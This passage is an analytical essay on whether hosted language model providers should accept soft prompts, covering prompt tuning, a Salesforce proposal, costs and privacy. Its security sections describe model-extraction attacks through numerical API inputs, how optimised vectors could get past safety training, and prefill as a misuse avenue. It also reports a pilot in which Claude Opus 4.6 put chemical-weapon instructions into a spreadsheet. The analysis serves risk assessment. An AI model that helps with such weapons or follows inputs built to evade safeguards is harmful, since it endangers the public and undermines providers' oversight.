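# Soft Prompts as an Input to Hosted Language Models: The Risks and the Case For and Against Offering Them

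## What a soft prompt is and how one could reach a hosted model

A soft prompt is a short sequence of numerical vectors that goes into a language model ahead of the user's text, where written instructions would normally go. A training procedure finds the vectors by adjusting their numbers until the model does some task well, such as sorting film reviews by sentiment or describing a table of data in a sentence. The training doesn't change the model itself. Researchers at Stanford and Google described the two best-known versions of the technique in 2021.

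In that early work, the researchers ran the models themselves. In most commercial use, a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic keeps the model on its own servers and answers requests that customers send over a network. The customers never handle the model's weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model computes. *Vector Prompt Interfaces Should Be Exposed to Enable Customization* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from Salesforce, argues that providers should let these customers send vectors as well as text. Judging that proposal, or the objections to it, requires knowing where in the model the vectors go and who would have made them.

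### From text to attention

A language model computes with numbers, so text must first be converted into them. The provider's software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number in that vocabulary. It then uses that number to find the token's row in a table that is part of the model. Each row is a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called the token's embedding. A text of n tokens becomes a grid of n rows. The model's later steps use only this grid, and they work the same way whether or not its rows came from the table.

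The grid passes through a stack of layers. The relevant part of each layer is attention, which multiplies the vector at each position by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the query at position i with the key at each position j and gives j a weight proportional to exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d), where d is the length of a key and the weights for each i add up to one. It then uses the weighted sum of the values to update the vector at position i. In GPT-type models, which work from left to right, a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the first positions can affect everything that follows. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the last position into a probability for each token in the vocabulary, the software picks one, and the process repeats for the next token.

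A soft prompt skips tokenization and the embedding lookup. IBM's product documentation page *Prompt tuning* says the technique bypasses the conversion of text into vectors and crafts a "prompt vector" directly. If the soft prompt has p vectors, the software places them as extra rows above the n rows from the text, and the model receives a grid of p + n rows. Pseudocode in *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, shows that the attention layer computes keys and values for the extra rows just as it does for the text rows, so later positions can attend to them.

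The survey *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021) describes soft prompts as removing the constraint that the vectors in a prompt must be the embeddings of natural-language words. A text prompt of twenty tokens is also a soft prompt of twenty vectors, each copied from the model's embedding table. Soft prompts can therefore do anything that text of the same length can do. A definition cannot establish how much more they can do, or whether the extra capability is useful or dangerous.

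### Prompt tuning and prefix-tuning

Prompt tuning is the simpler of the two methods from 2021. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) froze all the weights of T5, a family of Google models. They took example inputs X with correct outputs Y, put a soft prompt P in front of each input, and looked for the P that maximises Pr(Y | [P; X]), the probability of the correct outputs.

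The search uses gradients, which measure how much a small increase in each number in P would raise or lower the model's error. The computer calculates them by working backwards from the output through every layer, which normally requires having the weights. It then shifts each number slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. Lester and colleagues did this for 30,000 steps, using 32 examples at a time. They tried starting with random values, the embeddings of common words, and the embeddings of the possible answers. Starting with the answers worked best in small models, but the choice didn't matter in the largest.

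On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tests, prompt tuning did worse than retraining the whole model when the model was small, but matched it at 11 billion weights. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* likewise reports parity at about 10 billion. This is encouraging for adapting large models without retraining them, but the tests had short, checkable answers, unlike the open-ended work that customers now give to hosted models.

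Prefix-tuning inserts trainable vectors at every layer of the network. Li and Liang (2021) reasoned in *Prefix-Tuning* that vectors at the input are "strictly more expressive" than words, but that their influence still has to pass through all the layers. The model computes its internal state at ordinary positions from the input and what came before, but at the prefix positions it copies in stored keys and values. The prefix came to about 0.1% of the model's parameters, or some 250,000 numbers, for turning a data table into a sentence. It did about as well as full retraining on that task, but fell a little short on summarising news articles, scoring 35.05 against 37.25 on a standard measure of overlap with human-written summaries.

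The two methods require a provider to give different kinds of access. A soft prompt enters only at the input, and the model processes it as it would process words. In a left-to-right model, those vectors also produce keys and values in every layer, but the model computes these itself, so only some combinations can arise. A prefix like Li and Liang's lets its maker set the internal state of every layer directly. Yang and colleagues describe the more limited method in their proposal, with vectors injected where the model encodes its input.

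### How prefill, adapters and fine-tuning differ

Prefill is easy to confuse with a soft prompt because both give the model something to continue from, and the word "prefix" adds to the confusion. In its developer guide *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, Anthropic told customers to write the first words of the model's answer and let the model continue from there. A customer who wants structured data might supply an opening bracket, for example. Prefill comes after the question and is ordinary text, so it is split into tokens and looked up in the same table as all other text, and anyone who sees the request can read it.

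As Lester and colleagues explain, an adapter changes the model, while a soft prompt adds to the input and leaves the model fixed. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the provider loads alongside the original ones. Early adapters sat between the layers and added around 2–4% to the number of parameters, according to Li and Liang. The now common LoRA type adds a small correction to the existing weight matrices. Full fine-tuning can alter every weight, so it leaves the provider with a new copy of the model to store. For the largest T5, a copy takes 42 GiB, while a soft prompt of five vectors has 20,480 numbers and takes about 40 kilobytes at 16 bits per number.

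No one can read adapters or fine-tuned weights. One can compare them with the original and test how the altered model behaves, but there is no text to inspect. A provider that accepted soft prompts would face about the same problem, even though soft prompts enter the model the same way words do. Lester and colleagues tried to translate theirs by finding the vocabulary words nearest to each vector. The words nearest a single vector were often closely related, such as five variants of "technology", but the sequences as wholes showed little that a person could interpret.

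### How much a soft prompt holds, and how much of it counts

In a model with a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and embeddings of 4,096 numbers, each token in a text prompt carries at most about 17 bits (log₂ 128,256). A text prompt of twenty tokens therefore carries at most about 339 bits, or roughly 42 bytes. A soft prompt of twenty vectors, at 16 bits per number, occupies 20 × 4,096 × 16 = 1,310,720 bits, or 160 kilobytes, so it has room for nearly 3,900 times as much.

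Text can make up for its lower density with length, so this ratio does not measure power. With the same vocabulary, about 77,000 tokens hold as many bits as the twenty vectors, and providers already accept more than that. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* for October 2026 list a context window of a million tokens for the small model Claude Haiku 5.5. If the only worry were how much information a customer can send to a model, it would already apply to long text prompts.

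Much of a soft prompt's capacity also seems to go unused. Lester and colleagues trained prompts of 1, 5, 20, 100 and 150 vectors. They found only marginal gains beyond 20 vectors and a slight loss beyond 100 in the larger models. The largest model gave strong results with a single vector. Several vectors in the longer prompts often had the same nearest words, which they took as a possible sign of spare capacity. In *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service*, Sun, Shao and colleagues (2022) adjusted a prompt of 50 vectors, each with 1,024 numbers, by varying only 500 numbers, about one hundredth of the prompt's total. They still got good results on sentiment and topic classification.

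These experiments show how few numbers an ordinary classification task needs. They weren't designed to find the limit of what someone could do with the remaining capacity, and they don't. The 339 bits are an equally poor guide to how much text can influence a model. "Answer in French" is only a few tokens long, but it changes every word of the reply because the model has learned how to respond to such a request. A prompt's effect depends on the responses the model learned in training, and only loosely on the prompt's size.

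The more important difference is probably in which vectors each kind of prompt can use. At each position, a text prompt can use only one of 128,256 vectors. A soft prompt can use any vector that the number format can represent, including those in regions that contain no words and that no text examples covered during training, including safety training. This is a reason to test how models respond to such vectors, but it is not yet evidence that they behave badly.

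### Four arrangements that the debate merges

Prompt tuning is one way of finding a soft prompt. Whether a provider accepts soft prompts is a separate decision, and Yang and colleagues insist on distinguishing the interface a provider offers from the method used to produce its input. The distinction is sound, but assessing risk also requires knowing who made the vector and from what. At least four arrangements are possible.

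| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who sees the training data | Who can inspect the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider trains the vector from the customer's data and keeps it | The provider | The customer and the provider | The provider has the vector and the data; the customer can test behaviour |
| The customer uploads a vector trained elsewhere | The provider, and normally also whoever trained the vector | The customer, or whoever trained the vector for it | Both have the vector and can test it; the provider lacks the data |
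| The customer searches for a vector by repeated queries | The provider | The customer; the provider receives the example texts but need not receive the correct answers | Both have the vector and can test it; the provider can also watch the search |
| The customer loads a third party's vector | The provider, and normally also the third party | The third party | Customer and provider can test the vector; neither has the data unless the third party shares it |

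When the provider trains the soft prompt, the vectors can stay on its servers. IBM documents a service like this. The customer supplies pairs of inputs and desired outputs, then sends ordinary requests to the tuned result. The provider can screen the examples before training on them and can refuse the job. This is much like offering fine-tuning, except that the training produces something smaller. Experience with such a service is weak evidence of what would happen if customers could send their own vectors.

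A soft prompt is specific to one model, because its vectors must have the right length and their effect depends on that model's weights. Whoever computes the gradients to train it needs those weights. Customers can get them if the provider hosts a model whose weights are public. If the model is proprietary, customers would have to train the soft prompt on another model and hope it carries over, or get gradients from the provider. Letting customers upload soft prompts to a proprietary model would therefore be of limited use until they had a practical way to make them.

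A customer can get around this by searching with queries. The customer sends a candidate vector with some example texts, scores the model's output, adjusts the vector and tries again. Sun and colleagues set a budget of 8,000 calls and assumed a service that accepts vectors and returns numerical scores for the possible answers. The method works less well with large prompts. *ZIP* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts of 1, 8 and 64 vectors on CLIP, a model that links images to text. With gradients, extra vectors could help, at least up to a moderate number. With a basic query-only method, extra vectors made training slower and the results worse. The paper's improved method trained just 417 numbers, with 5,000 queries per task. A search like this would also be easy to notice, because the provider would see thousands of requests in which the same few texts recur and only the vector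 changes. It is less clear whether the provider could tell an honest search from a hostile one.

In the first three arrangements, the customer knows what the vector is for and is either an honest user or the source of the trouble. A customer who loads a third party's file knows at most what the third party has claimed, and may be the victim. Loading such a file is like installing a program from a stranger, and the safeguards that suit it (signatures, trusted sources, tests before use) do little against a customer who has made a vector to get past the model's safety training. An argument about hidden behaviour in shared files and an argument about customers who evade refusals may therefore both be right but bear on different policies.

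### What large providers accept now

OpenAI's and Anthropic's main interfaces take content that people can produce without knowing anything about the model's vectors. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference for its Responses API, describes the input as text, images or files. Anthropic's *Create a Message* describes the input as messages with text, images or both. Neither description includes soft prompts. Images are a partial exception in principle, because models usually turn images into vectors too, but the provider's software computes those vectors and the customer cannot set them directly.

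OpenAI accepts one kind of content that its customers cannot read. It can return the model's reasoning in encrypted form for the customer to send back with the next request. Because OpenAI produced that content itself, accepting it avoids most of the difficulty of accepting a customer's soft prompt, which would be both unreadable and from an outside source.

Providers have recently been restricting access to related interfaces. Anthropic warned on 7 October 2026 that requests with prefill can fail with an error on Claude Haiku 5.5. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, even existing customers of its self-serve fine-tuning will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Neither company mentioned soft prompts in these announcements. IBM offered prompt tuning as a product but now marks it as deprecated and due for removal.

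## The case for letting customers supply soft prompts

Yang and colleagues presented their proposal in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They consider the problem from the perspective of a company that builds products on a model it doesn't own. Such a company may have dozens of tasks that change from month to month. In their account, it has two poor ways to adapt the model to these tasks. Its developers can keep adding instructions and examples to a text prompt until it is long, brittle and hard to maintain, or they can pay for fine-tuning and then manage a growing collection of model versions.

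The argument for accepting soft prompts as well has four premises:

- Text prompts stop improving after a modest number of training examples, while soft prompts go on improving.
- Fine-tuning is too slow and costly for many short-lived tasks.
- A soft prompt leaves the weights alone, so one copy of the model can serve every customer and every task.
- Customers would still see only the model's outputs, so accepting vectors gives them no new way to observe the provider's secrets.

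Yang and colleagues conclude that providers should accept fixed-length vectors as input and let customers store and reuse them. They don't claim that soft prompts beat text on every task, or that providers should stop offering fine-tuning.

The premises are largely independent. Even if soft prompts are no better than good text prompts, they might still be cheaper to run. A provider could also agree that they are better and cheaper but refuse them because of the risk.

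### The evidence that text prompts stop improving

The main experiment used SST-5, a set of film-review sentences graded on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Yang and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3 with eight billion weights throughout and varied the number of labelled sentences available to improve the prompt. They compared a prompt written by a person, a text prompt improved by TextGrad, and a soft prompt trained with gradients. TextGrad is a program that has a language model criticise a prompt's results in words and then rewrite the prompt.

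The handwritten prompt gave steady but limited results. TextGrad's prompt improved with a small amount of data and then levelled off, while the soft prompt kept improving over the whole range of data sizes. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that text itself limits performance.

The experiment doesn't show that the text format caused the plateau, because the two prompts differed in how they were improved as well as in their form. Gradient training uses the examples to adjust the soft prompt directly. TextGrad turns them into written advice, and a language model can use only a limited amount of it at once, so the plateau might come from TextGrad instead. The experiment would have been more informative if it had also tested a long text prompt containing several hundred of the labelled sentences and an adapter trained on the same data. The adapter would probably have kept improving too,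 in which case the result would be evidence for gradient training in general and weaker evidence for soft prompts in particular.

The sentiment task also suits soft prompts, because thousands of labels can teach a model where the graders drew the line between "negative" and "very negative", which is hard to put into words. Soft prompts are a worse fit for a company that wants its support agent to follow a refund policy, because the policy is already written down and labelled examples are scarce. We can't tell from one sentiment task how common each kind of work is among customers.

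To explain the difference, Yang and colleagues compared the model's attention on SST-5 sentences under a soft prompt of 32 vectors and a text prompt from TextGrad. They show maps for layers 12 and 20 and say other layers look similar. With the text prompt, words in the review attended mostly to their neighbours and to a marker at the start of the input. With the soft prompt, the review words attended broadly to the learned vectors in both layers. Yang and colleagues call the vectors "persistent and globally addressable control anchors".

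The attention maps show that the model uses the vectors, which is expected because training rewarded vectors that affected the answer. They don't show that broad attention gives better control, because the effect of attending to a position also depends on the value stored there. A word that receives attention from only a few positions can still determine the answer.

### Searching for a soft prompt without gradients

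Yang and colleagues acknowledge that customers of a closed model can't train a soft prompt the way they did. They treat the gradient-trained result as an upper bound on what soft prompts can do, and say that methods without gradients "generally fall short" of it. The size of that gap matters a great deal for the proposal.

Black-box tuning, a method from Sun and colleagues, makes the search manageable by reducing how many numbers it has to adjust. They write the soft prompt as p = Az + p₀, where p₀ is a starting prompt, A is a fixed table of random numbers, and z is a list of 500 numbers. The search changes only z, and multiplying by A spreads each change across the whole prompt.

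To search for a good z, the program draws 20 versions from a bell-shaped distribution, sends the 20 resulting prompts to the model with the training examples, and scores the answers. It then moves and reshapes the distribution towards the versions that did best, and draws 20 more. A limit of 8,000 calls allows 400 rounds. Each call covers the entire training set, so on a task with two classes and 16 examples of each, the model processes 256,000 inputs in total.

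Sun and colleagues tested this on RoBERTa-large, a model from 2019 that fills in missing words, with 16 training examples per category. The table gives the scores for classifying film reviews by sentiment (two categories) and encyclopedia entries by topic (14 categories), along with the average over seven tasks.

| Method | Needs gradients | Sentiment | Topics | Average of seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
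| Handwritten prompt | No | 79.8 | 41.3 | 62.6 |
| Examples placed in the prompt | No | 79.8 | 34.8 | 59.4 |
| Black-box tuning | No | 89.6 | 87.8 | 73.0 |
| Prompt tuning | Yes | 68.2 | 87.8 | 63.5 |
| Retraining the whole model | Yes | 85.4 | 98.0 | 78.9 |

Black-box tuning beat ordinary prompt tuning by almost ten points on average, which seems to contradict the concession by Yang and colleagues. Sun and colleagues suspect that gradient training overfits on so few examples and that a cruder search is less prone to this. They also raised black-box tuning's average to 83.9, above that of full retraining, by starting three of the tasks from a soft prompt already trained on a large public dataset. Prompt tuning with the same starting prompt reached 74.4.

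These results are good news for a customer with a few dozen labelled examples and a simple classification task. They don't support the first premise, which is about what happens as the data grows. The proposal needs soft prompts to keep improving with more data even when customers train them without gradients. The evidence for that improvement comes from gradient training, while the evidence that customers can do without gradients comes from very small datasets.

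Later work narrowed the gap more on some tasks than on others. Zheng, Tan and colleagues (*Black-box Prompt Tuning with Subspace Learning*, 2023) replaced the random table A with one learned from similar tasks. With 128 training examples and 8,000 calls, their method reached 88.0% on a film-review task, against 85.3% for the better of two versions of prefix-tuning with gradients. On writing short descriptions from data, it scored 49.1 on a measure of overlap with human-written text, compared with 38 to 42 for earlier black-box methods and 57.3 for prefix-tuning.

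Their method also requires more from the provider. Learning the table takes gradients, so they suggest that providers do it once and let many customers reuse the result. The customer's task has to resemble the tasks the table was learned from. When Zheng and colleagues used tables learned from unrelated tasks, accuracy on the film reviews fell to between 67% and 73%. Their method also inserts vectors at every layer, which requires more access than Yang and colleagues' method does.

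Most of these searches also rely on numerical scores for the possible answers, which show whether a change helped slightly even if the answer stayed the same. In *Reliable Gradient-free and Likelihood-free Prompt Tuning*, Shen, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) used only the label the model chose. They kept the prompts that got enough labels right and raised that threshold step by step. They describe the results as competitive with methods that use the scores, although the search that Sun and colleagues use often got stuck with only labels.

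Customers can probably find useful soft prompts for classification through queries alone. The case is much weaker for open-ended writing, where gradient-free search did worse and someone has to grade every answer. These language experiments also used small, old models. RoBERTa-large has a few hundred million weights, and Zheng and colleagues used BERT and a mid-sized GPT-2. The proposal is most practical for customers who rent a model with public weights, although those customers can also train adapters.

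### Time and money

Yang and colleagues claim that fine-tuning is too slow but give no timings. Sun and colleagues timed both methods on a single graphics card and found little difference. On the sentiment task, retraining all of RoBERTa-large took 9.8 minutes, and black-box tuning took 10.1, or 6.1 with faster software. On a news-topic task, retraining took 13.1 minutes, and black-box tuning took 17.7 with the faster software.

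On the sentiment task, black-box tuning used 3.0 gigabytes of server memory, while retraining the model used 7.3. After training, the provider can process requests for different tasks together on one model, instead of running a separate copy for each. Adapters also use a shared model, which removes much of this advantage. The savings are therefore a strong reason to prefer soft prompts to full fine-tuning, but only a modest reason to prefer them to adapters.

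Soft prompts could also replace long instructions. Suppose a company makes a million calls, each with the same 3,000-token instruction, 500 tokens from the user and a 300-token answer, and that 32 vectors could do the same job as the instruction. For illustration, assume that input tokens cost $1 per million and output tokens $5 per million, with a 90% discount on repeated text that the provider has already processed and stored. Each vector is billed as one token, which is how NVIDIA's Dynamo software for running models reports usage.

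| Cost of a million calls | Text, no discount | Text, cached | 32 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | $3,000 | $300 | $32 |
| User's text | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| Answers | $1,500 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Total | $5,000 | $2,300 | $2,032 |

The soft prompt cuts the bill by 59% without the caching discount, but by $268, or about 12%, with it. Caching already removes most of the cost that soft prompts would, and the customer doesn't have to train anything or give up a readable instruction. Other prices would change the totals, but the comparison depends mainly on the discount.

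Finding the soft prompt also costs money. A search like the one by Sun and colleagues, with 8,000 calls and 32 examples per call, would process 256,000 requests and cost about $520 at the same prices. The search would pay for itself after roughly 175,000 calls compared with uncached text, but only after more than 1.9 million compared with cached text. This assumes that the search succeeds on a task with 300-token answers, which the results on text generation give some reason to doubt.

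Yang and colleagues also point out that long prompts slow the model down and use up context space. A 3,000-token instruction takes 0.3% of a million-token context window, so saving space is rarely a good reason to replace it with a soft prompt. Speed may matter more to companies whose users are waiting for an answer.

### Trained caches for long documents

The savings could be much larger for long documents. When a provider caches text, it stores the keys and values that each attention layer computed for every token. In Llama 3 8B, these take about 128 kilobytes per token, so a 100,000-token manual takes up about 13 gigabytes. The provider has to keep all of that available while customers ask questions about the manual.

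A trained cache replaces those keys and values with a much shorter set found by gradient training. A cache with 2,000 positions would need about 260 megabytes. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) has a model generate conversations about the document, then trains the short cache until the model responds much as it would with the whole document in its context. The paper reports answers about as good as those from the full text on several long-document tests, using a fraction of the memory. Training takes considerable computation, so it makes sense only for documents that many people will ask about.

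This is a better economic argument than the one about replacing a short instruction, but it supports a different interface. A trained cache sets keys and values in every layer, as prefix-tuning does, while Yang and colleagues propose vectors at the input only. The customer also doesn't need to supply vectors, because it could upload the manual as text and have the provider train and store the cache. That would give most of the saving and leave the provider with a document it can read.

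### Whether vectors keep a customer's text private

Another argument for accepting vectors is privacy. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings*, a page in the documentation for Dynamo, describes them as a secure alternative to text that "significantly enhances privacy and data security". The customer converts its text into embeddings before sending anything, so the server never receives the words.

Sending ordinary text as embedding vectors does very little to hide it from whoever runs the server. Each vector is a row of the model's embedding table, and the operator has the same table, so it can look up the row and recover the token. A little random noise wouldn't prevent this, because the nearest row would usually still be the right one, and a lot of noise would probably spoil the answers. The operator can also read the model's reply, which is ordinary text. Vectors might still keep the customer's words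 out of a log that an employee glances at.

A trained soft prompt hides more than embedded text does, because its vectors don't match rows in the model's embedding table. A hospital could train a soft prompt on patient records using its own copy of an open model, then send only the vectors to a hosting company. The records would stay in the hospital unless someone reconstructed them from the vectors. The hospital would lose this benefit if it had to search for a soft prompt by querying the hosted model, because it would send the records to the provider thousands of times.

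NVIDIA's documented interface also differs from the one in the Salesforce proposal. Dynamo ignores the text in a request that also contains vectors, so the customer must convert the user's words into vectors too, which requires a copy of the model's embedding table. That is easy with a public model, but a provider with a secret model would have to publish the table or, as Yang and colleagues envisage, accept vectors alongside ordinary text.

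### What happens when the provider updates the model

A company can usually move a text prompt to a new model and fix whatever stops working, because its staff can read it. They cannot do this with a soft prompt. If the new model uses embeddings of a different length, software such as Dynamo rejects the vectors with an error. If the length is the same but the weights have changed, the request goes through, but the vectors may have a different effect. This is worse for the customer than an error, because they may not notice the change until the answers go wrong.

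The customer then has to train again, so it needs to keep its examples and tests. In the cost example, it would pay the $520 for each new model and would have to make almost two million calls before the next update to recover that money compared with using cached text. The search may also need adjusting. Zheng and colleagues report that earlier work found one way of drawing the random table A worked well only on RoBERTa.

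Yang and colleagues count version management among the burdens of fine-tuning. Soft prompts reduce this burden because there are no altered models to maintain, but the prompts still have to be retrained for each new model. A provider that trained the vectors itself could rerun the job on stored examples whenever it released a model, whereas one that only accepted finished vectors could at most keep old models running longer.

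### Whether soft prompts help outsiders learn a model's secrets

Yang and colleagues defend the last premise with information theory. They assume that an attacker can send queries and see outputs, but can't see weights, gradients or internal activations, so everything it learns has to come through the outputs. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, each output token carries at most about 17 bits, as does each token of a text prompt. The limit on outputs is the same whether the attacker sends text or vectors.

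The limit is correct but too loose to protect a model. Eight billion weights at 16 bits each contain 128 billion bits. At 17 bits per token, 7.5 billion output tokens could in principle carry all of them, and at $5 per million tokens they would cost less than $40,000. Nobody knows how to copy a model this way, because an ordinary answer contains very little information about any particular weight, and recovering the weights from the answers is extremely hard. The weights stay secret because of these two difficulties, and an attacker's choice of inputs can affect both.

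Yang and colleagues partly grant this. They say vectors may make it more efficient to explore a model's behaviour, and they acknowledge that they have no formal proof of equal risk. But attackers care mostly about efficiency. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) reports, from tests on seven language models, that the number of queries an attack needs is inversely proportional to the information in each answer.

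Customers could also use vectors to learn some things they can't learn from text. Suppose a provider rotated the coordinates of its embedding table and changed the later weights to compensate. Every text prompt would still give the same answers, so customers couldn't detect the change using text. But a customer who sent the same vector before and after the change could get different answers. Knowing this would be of little use to a thief, but the example shows that vector and text queries can provide different information even under the same limit on output.

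Research on extracting models shows the risk more concretely. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models, up to a change of coordinates, for under $20. A language model computes scores for tens of thousands of tokens from a much shorter internal vector, so an attacker can use the scores to work out the vector's length and then the layer that produced them. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, used the same property to estimate the length of this vector in GPT-3.5 Turbo at about 4,096, for less than $1,000.

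Neither result involved soft prompts, but the attack by Carlini and colleagues relied on a numerical input. OpenAI and Google let customers add a number of their choice to the score of any token, and showed them the probabilities of the top tokens. The attack cost about ten times as much without the probabilities. After the researchers reported it, both companies changed their interfaces. An option that looked harmless had exposed part of the model, which is a reason to be cautious about soft prompts, a much richer numerical input.

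Carlini and colleagues also explain why older methods for copying whole networks fail on commercial language models. These methods change an input very slightly and measure how the output changes, but words can't be changed by such small amounts. Soft prompts would remove that obstacle but leave others. The models are far larger than any network researchers have copied, the known methods don't work on their attention layers and other components, and their outputs have limited precision.

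Researchers are making progress on some of these. In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, Hasan and Vassilev (2026) addressed the smooth functions that modern models use instead of older networks' simpler ones. They sent chosen vectors into one block of a small image model and read the block's raw output. With 8,193 queries, they recovered the directions of its hidden weights closely enough to build a substitute that agreed with the original classifier more than 92% of the time.

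A customer with a soft prompt would have nothing like that access. The customer's vectors would pass through every layer, and the customer would see only the output words or a few probabilities. The number of queries needed also grows with the square of the input size. Hasan and Vassilev give it as 2d² + 1 for an input of d numbers, so their 8,193 queries correspond to inputs of 64 numbers. A block that took 4,096 numbers would need about 33.6 million.

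A provider could lower the risk by accepting vectors but returning only words, without their scores. This would block the most direct attack, but most gradient-free searches for a good soft prompt use the same scores. Honest customers would be left with methods like the one by Shen and colleagues. Hiding the scores is also not a complete defence. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) shows that letting customers adjust token scores can leak exact internal values, even when they see only the chosen tokens. This finding doesn't carry over directly to soft prompts, because the adjustments act at the last step of the computation and a soft prompt acts at the first.

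On this evidence, soft prompts seem unlikely to let anyone copy a large commercial model soon. But the argument doesn't establish that they are "risk-equivalent" to text, because they would give attackers finer control over the input, and no one has measured how much that helps against a complete language model.

The threat model also leaves out attackers who want the model to produce something harmful and don't care about its weights. Instructions for making a weapon fit easily into an ordinary answer, so the capacity of the output channel doesn't limit these attackers. They need to find an input that gets past the model's safety training. Yang and colleagues mention adversarial prompting as something providers already deal with, but they report no tests of whether vectors make it easier to get a model to break its rules. Their concession about efficient search matters most here, because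 finding the right input is the attacker's whole task.

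## The case for refusing soft prompts or restricting them

OpenAI and Anthropic don't accept soft prompts, but neither seems to have published an argument against them. The case for refusing has to be pieced together from research on related attacks and from what providers have said and done about other kinds of input. The argument is roughly that providers built and tested their safeguards on text, whereas soft prompts are vectors, which are easier to optimise than words and produce a result nobody can read. It also holds that most customers can do their work without soft prompts, and that withdrawing them once customers depend on them is harder than refusing them from the start.

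A provider could accept this argument without believing that soft prompts are especially dangerous. If few customers would benefit and nobody has measured the risk, the provider loses little by refusing, and it can change its mind later. The minority of customers whose tasks suit soft prompts would be worse off.

### Where the premises come from

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 comes closest to providing a provider's own evidence for the first premise. In a small pilot, Anthropic gave the model a simulated desktop with a word processor and a spreadsheet, and had a second model try to get it to help with misuse. Opus 4.6 gave kinds of help that were absent or much rarer in text conversations. In one case, it put instructions for making a chemical weapon into a spreadsheet. Claude Opus 4.5 gave similar results, and Anthropic concluded that its usual safety training probably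 works less well in this setting.

The pilot tested desktop use rather than soft prompts, and it changed both the task and the form of the input, so it can't show which change weakened the refusals. But it is evidence against assuming that refusals learned in conversation will carry over to every other way of using a model. Soft prompts are probably even further from the training data than desktop use is, because developers train models to operate desktops but have no reason to train them on customers' vectors if they don't accept such vectors as input.

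Providers also use classifiers, separate programs that look for dangerous requests and answers. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, that model comes with one classifier for cybersecurity and another for biology, and a refusal can arrive before the model produces any output. Accepting soft prompts would weaken classifiers that check requests, because a soft prompt consists of vectors and contains no words to check, but classifiers that check the model's answers would work as before.

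Researchers have argued for the second premise more directly, and Yang and colleagues concede part of it. The obstacle that Carlini and colleagues describe for older attacks helps explain the premise. The smallest change to a text prompt replaces one token with another, and its effect is hard to predict. A small change to a number in a vector usually has a small effect, so an attacker can find which direction helps and keep going. A customer who can't see gradients or scores loses much of this advantage, so its size depends on what else the provider exposes.

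The third premise, that nobody can read a soft prompt, is based on Lester and colleagues' attempt to translate their vectors into words. It matters to customers' security staff as well as to providers. In August 2026, Anthropic began testing a feature that holds each prompt from a company's employees until the company's security server allows or denies it. If an employee's request included a soft prompt, the server could check where the soft prompt came from but couldn't read its instructions.

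The last two premises are inferred from how providers have handled other inputs, not soft prompts. Providers have withdrawn inputs because, they said, most customers no longer needed them, and the withdrawals have not gone smoothly.

### What open-weight models change

Anyone who wants to misuse a language model can download one whose weights are public. They can then compute gradients, train soft prompts, or remove the safety training by fine-tuning, all without a provider seeing it. If a public model is good enough for their purpose, a hosted provider that refuses soft prompts inconveniences honest customers while hardly affecting attackers.

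Soft prompts on a hosted model add danger only if the model can help with some harm that the best open model can't, and a soft prompt can get past the safeguards in cases where text would fail. A small hosted model that is no better than what people can download doesn't meet the first condition, so refusing soft prompts for it achieves very little. The most capable models may well meet that condition.

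Anthropic at least behaves as though it does. The company released Claude Mythos 5.1 only to participants in the Project Glasswing programme, but put the related Claude Fable 5.1 on general sale. In the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic repeated an earlier warning that it was becoming harder to rule out the next level of dangerous capability, for both biological weapons and automated research. A company that sells models has a commercial interest in calling them powerful, so the restricted release and the warning are better evidence of what Anthropic believes than of the true gap.

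The gap between hosted and open models also closes over time. If open models match a hosted model's dangerous abilities a year after its release, accepting soft prompts from the first day would create a year of extra exposure, while waiting a year would create hardly any. This suggests offering soft prompts on older models first, but older models don't stay available for long. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, a year after the date in the model's identifier, 5 August 2025. On that schedule, a provider that waited a year would have no time left to offer soft prompts on the model.

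The reply works best for companies that host open models. An attacker could already train a soft prompt on their own copy of the same weights, so the host would mainly provide hardware, which is useful because the largest open models are expensive to run. But the host can keep logs and close accounts, which nobody can do on an attacker's own machine. The Salesforce proposal is also most practical for these hosts.

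### Anthropic's removal of prefill

Prefill, which let customers write the start of the model's answer, is the closest recent case of a large provider removing a way to steer its model. Anthropic once promoted it as a "powerful technique" that could greatly improve results with a few sentences. Customers could supply the opening bracket of structured data, or put a character's name in brackets to keep the model in that role through a long story. Each token the model generates depends on everything before it, so an answer tends to continue as it began.

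Prefill, an unfinished answer that the model is given to continue, is useful to an attacker because an answer that begins by complying is likely to keep complying. Beginning with the Claude 4.6 models in February 2026, Anthropic's servers rejected any request that ended with prefill. Earlier models still accepted it.

Anthropic described the change differently in two places. In *Prompting best practices*, it told developers that models had become more intelligent and better at following instructions, so they no longer needed prefill for most of its uses. In the system card, it called prefill "a significant avenue for misuse in prior models" right after announcing the change, but didn't quite say that misuse was the reason for it.

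Anthropic may also have had a technical reason for removing prefill. It had already made prefill unavailable when a customer turned on extended thinking, a mode in which the model works through a problem before it answers. Prefill conflicts with this mode because it fixes the first words of the answer before the reasoning has started. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 always use extended thinking. So the removal is decent evidence that Anthropic took the misuse of prefill seriously, but weaker evidence that it would have dropped a feature it still found useful.

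The guidance for developers pairs the old uses with replacements:

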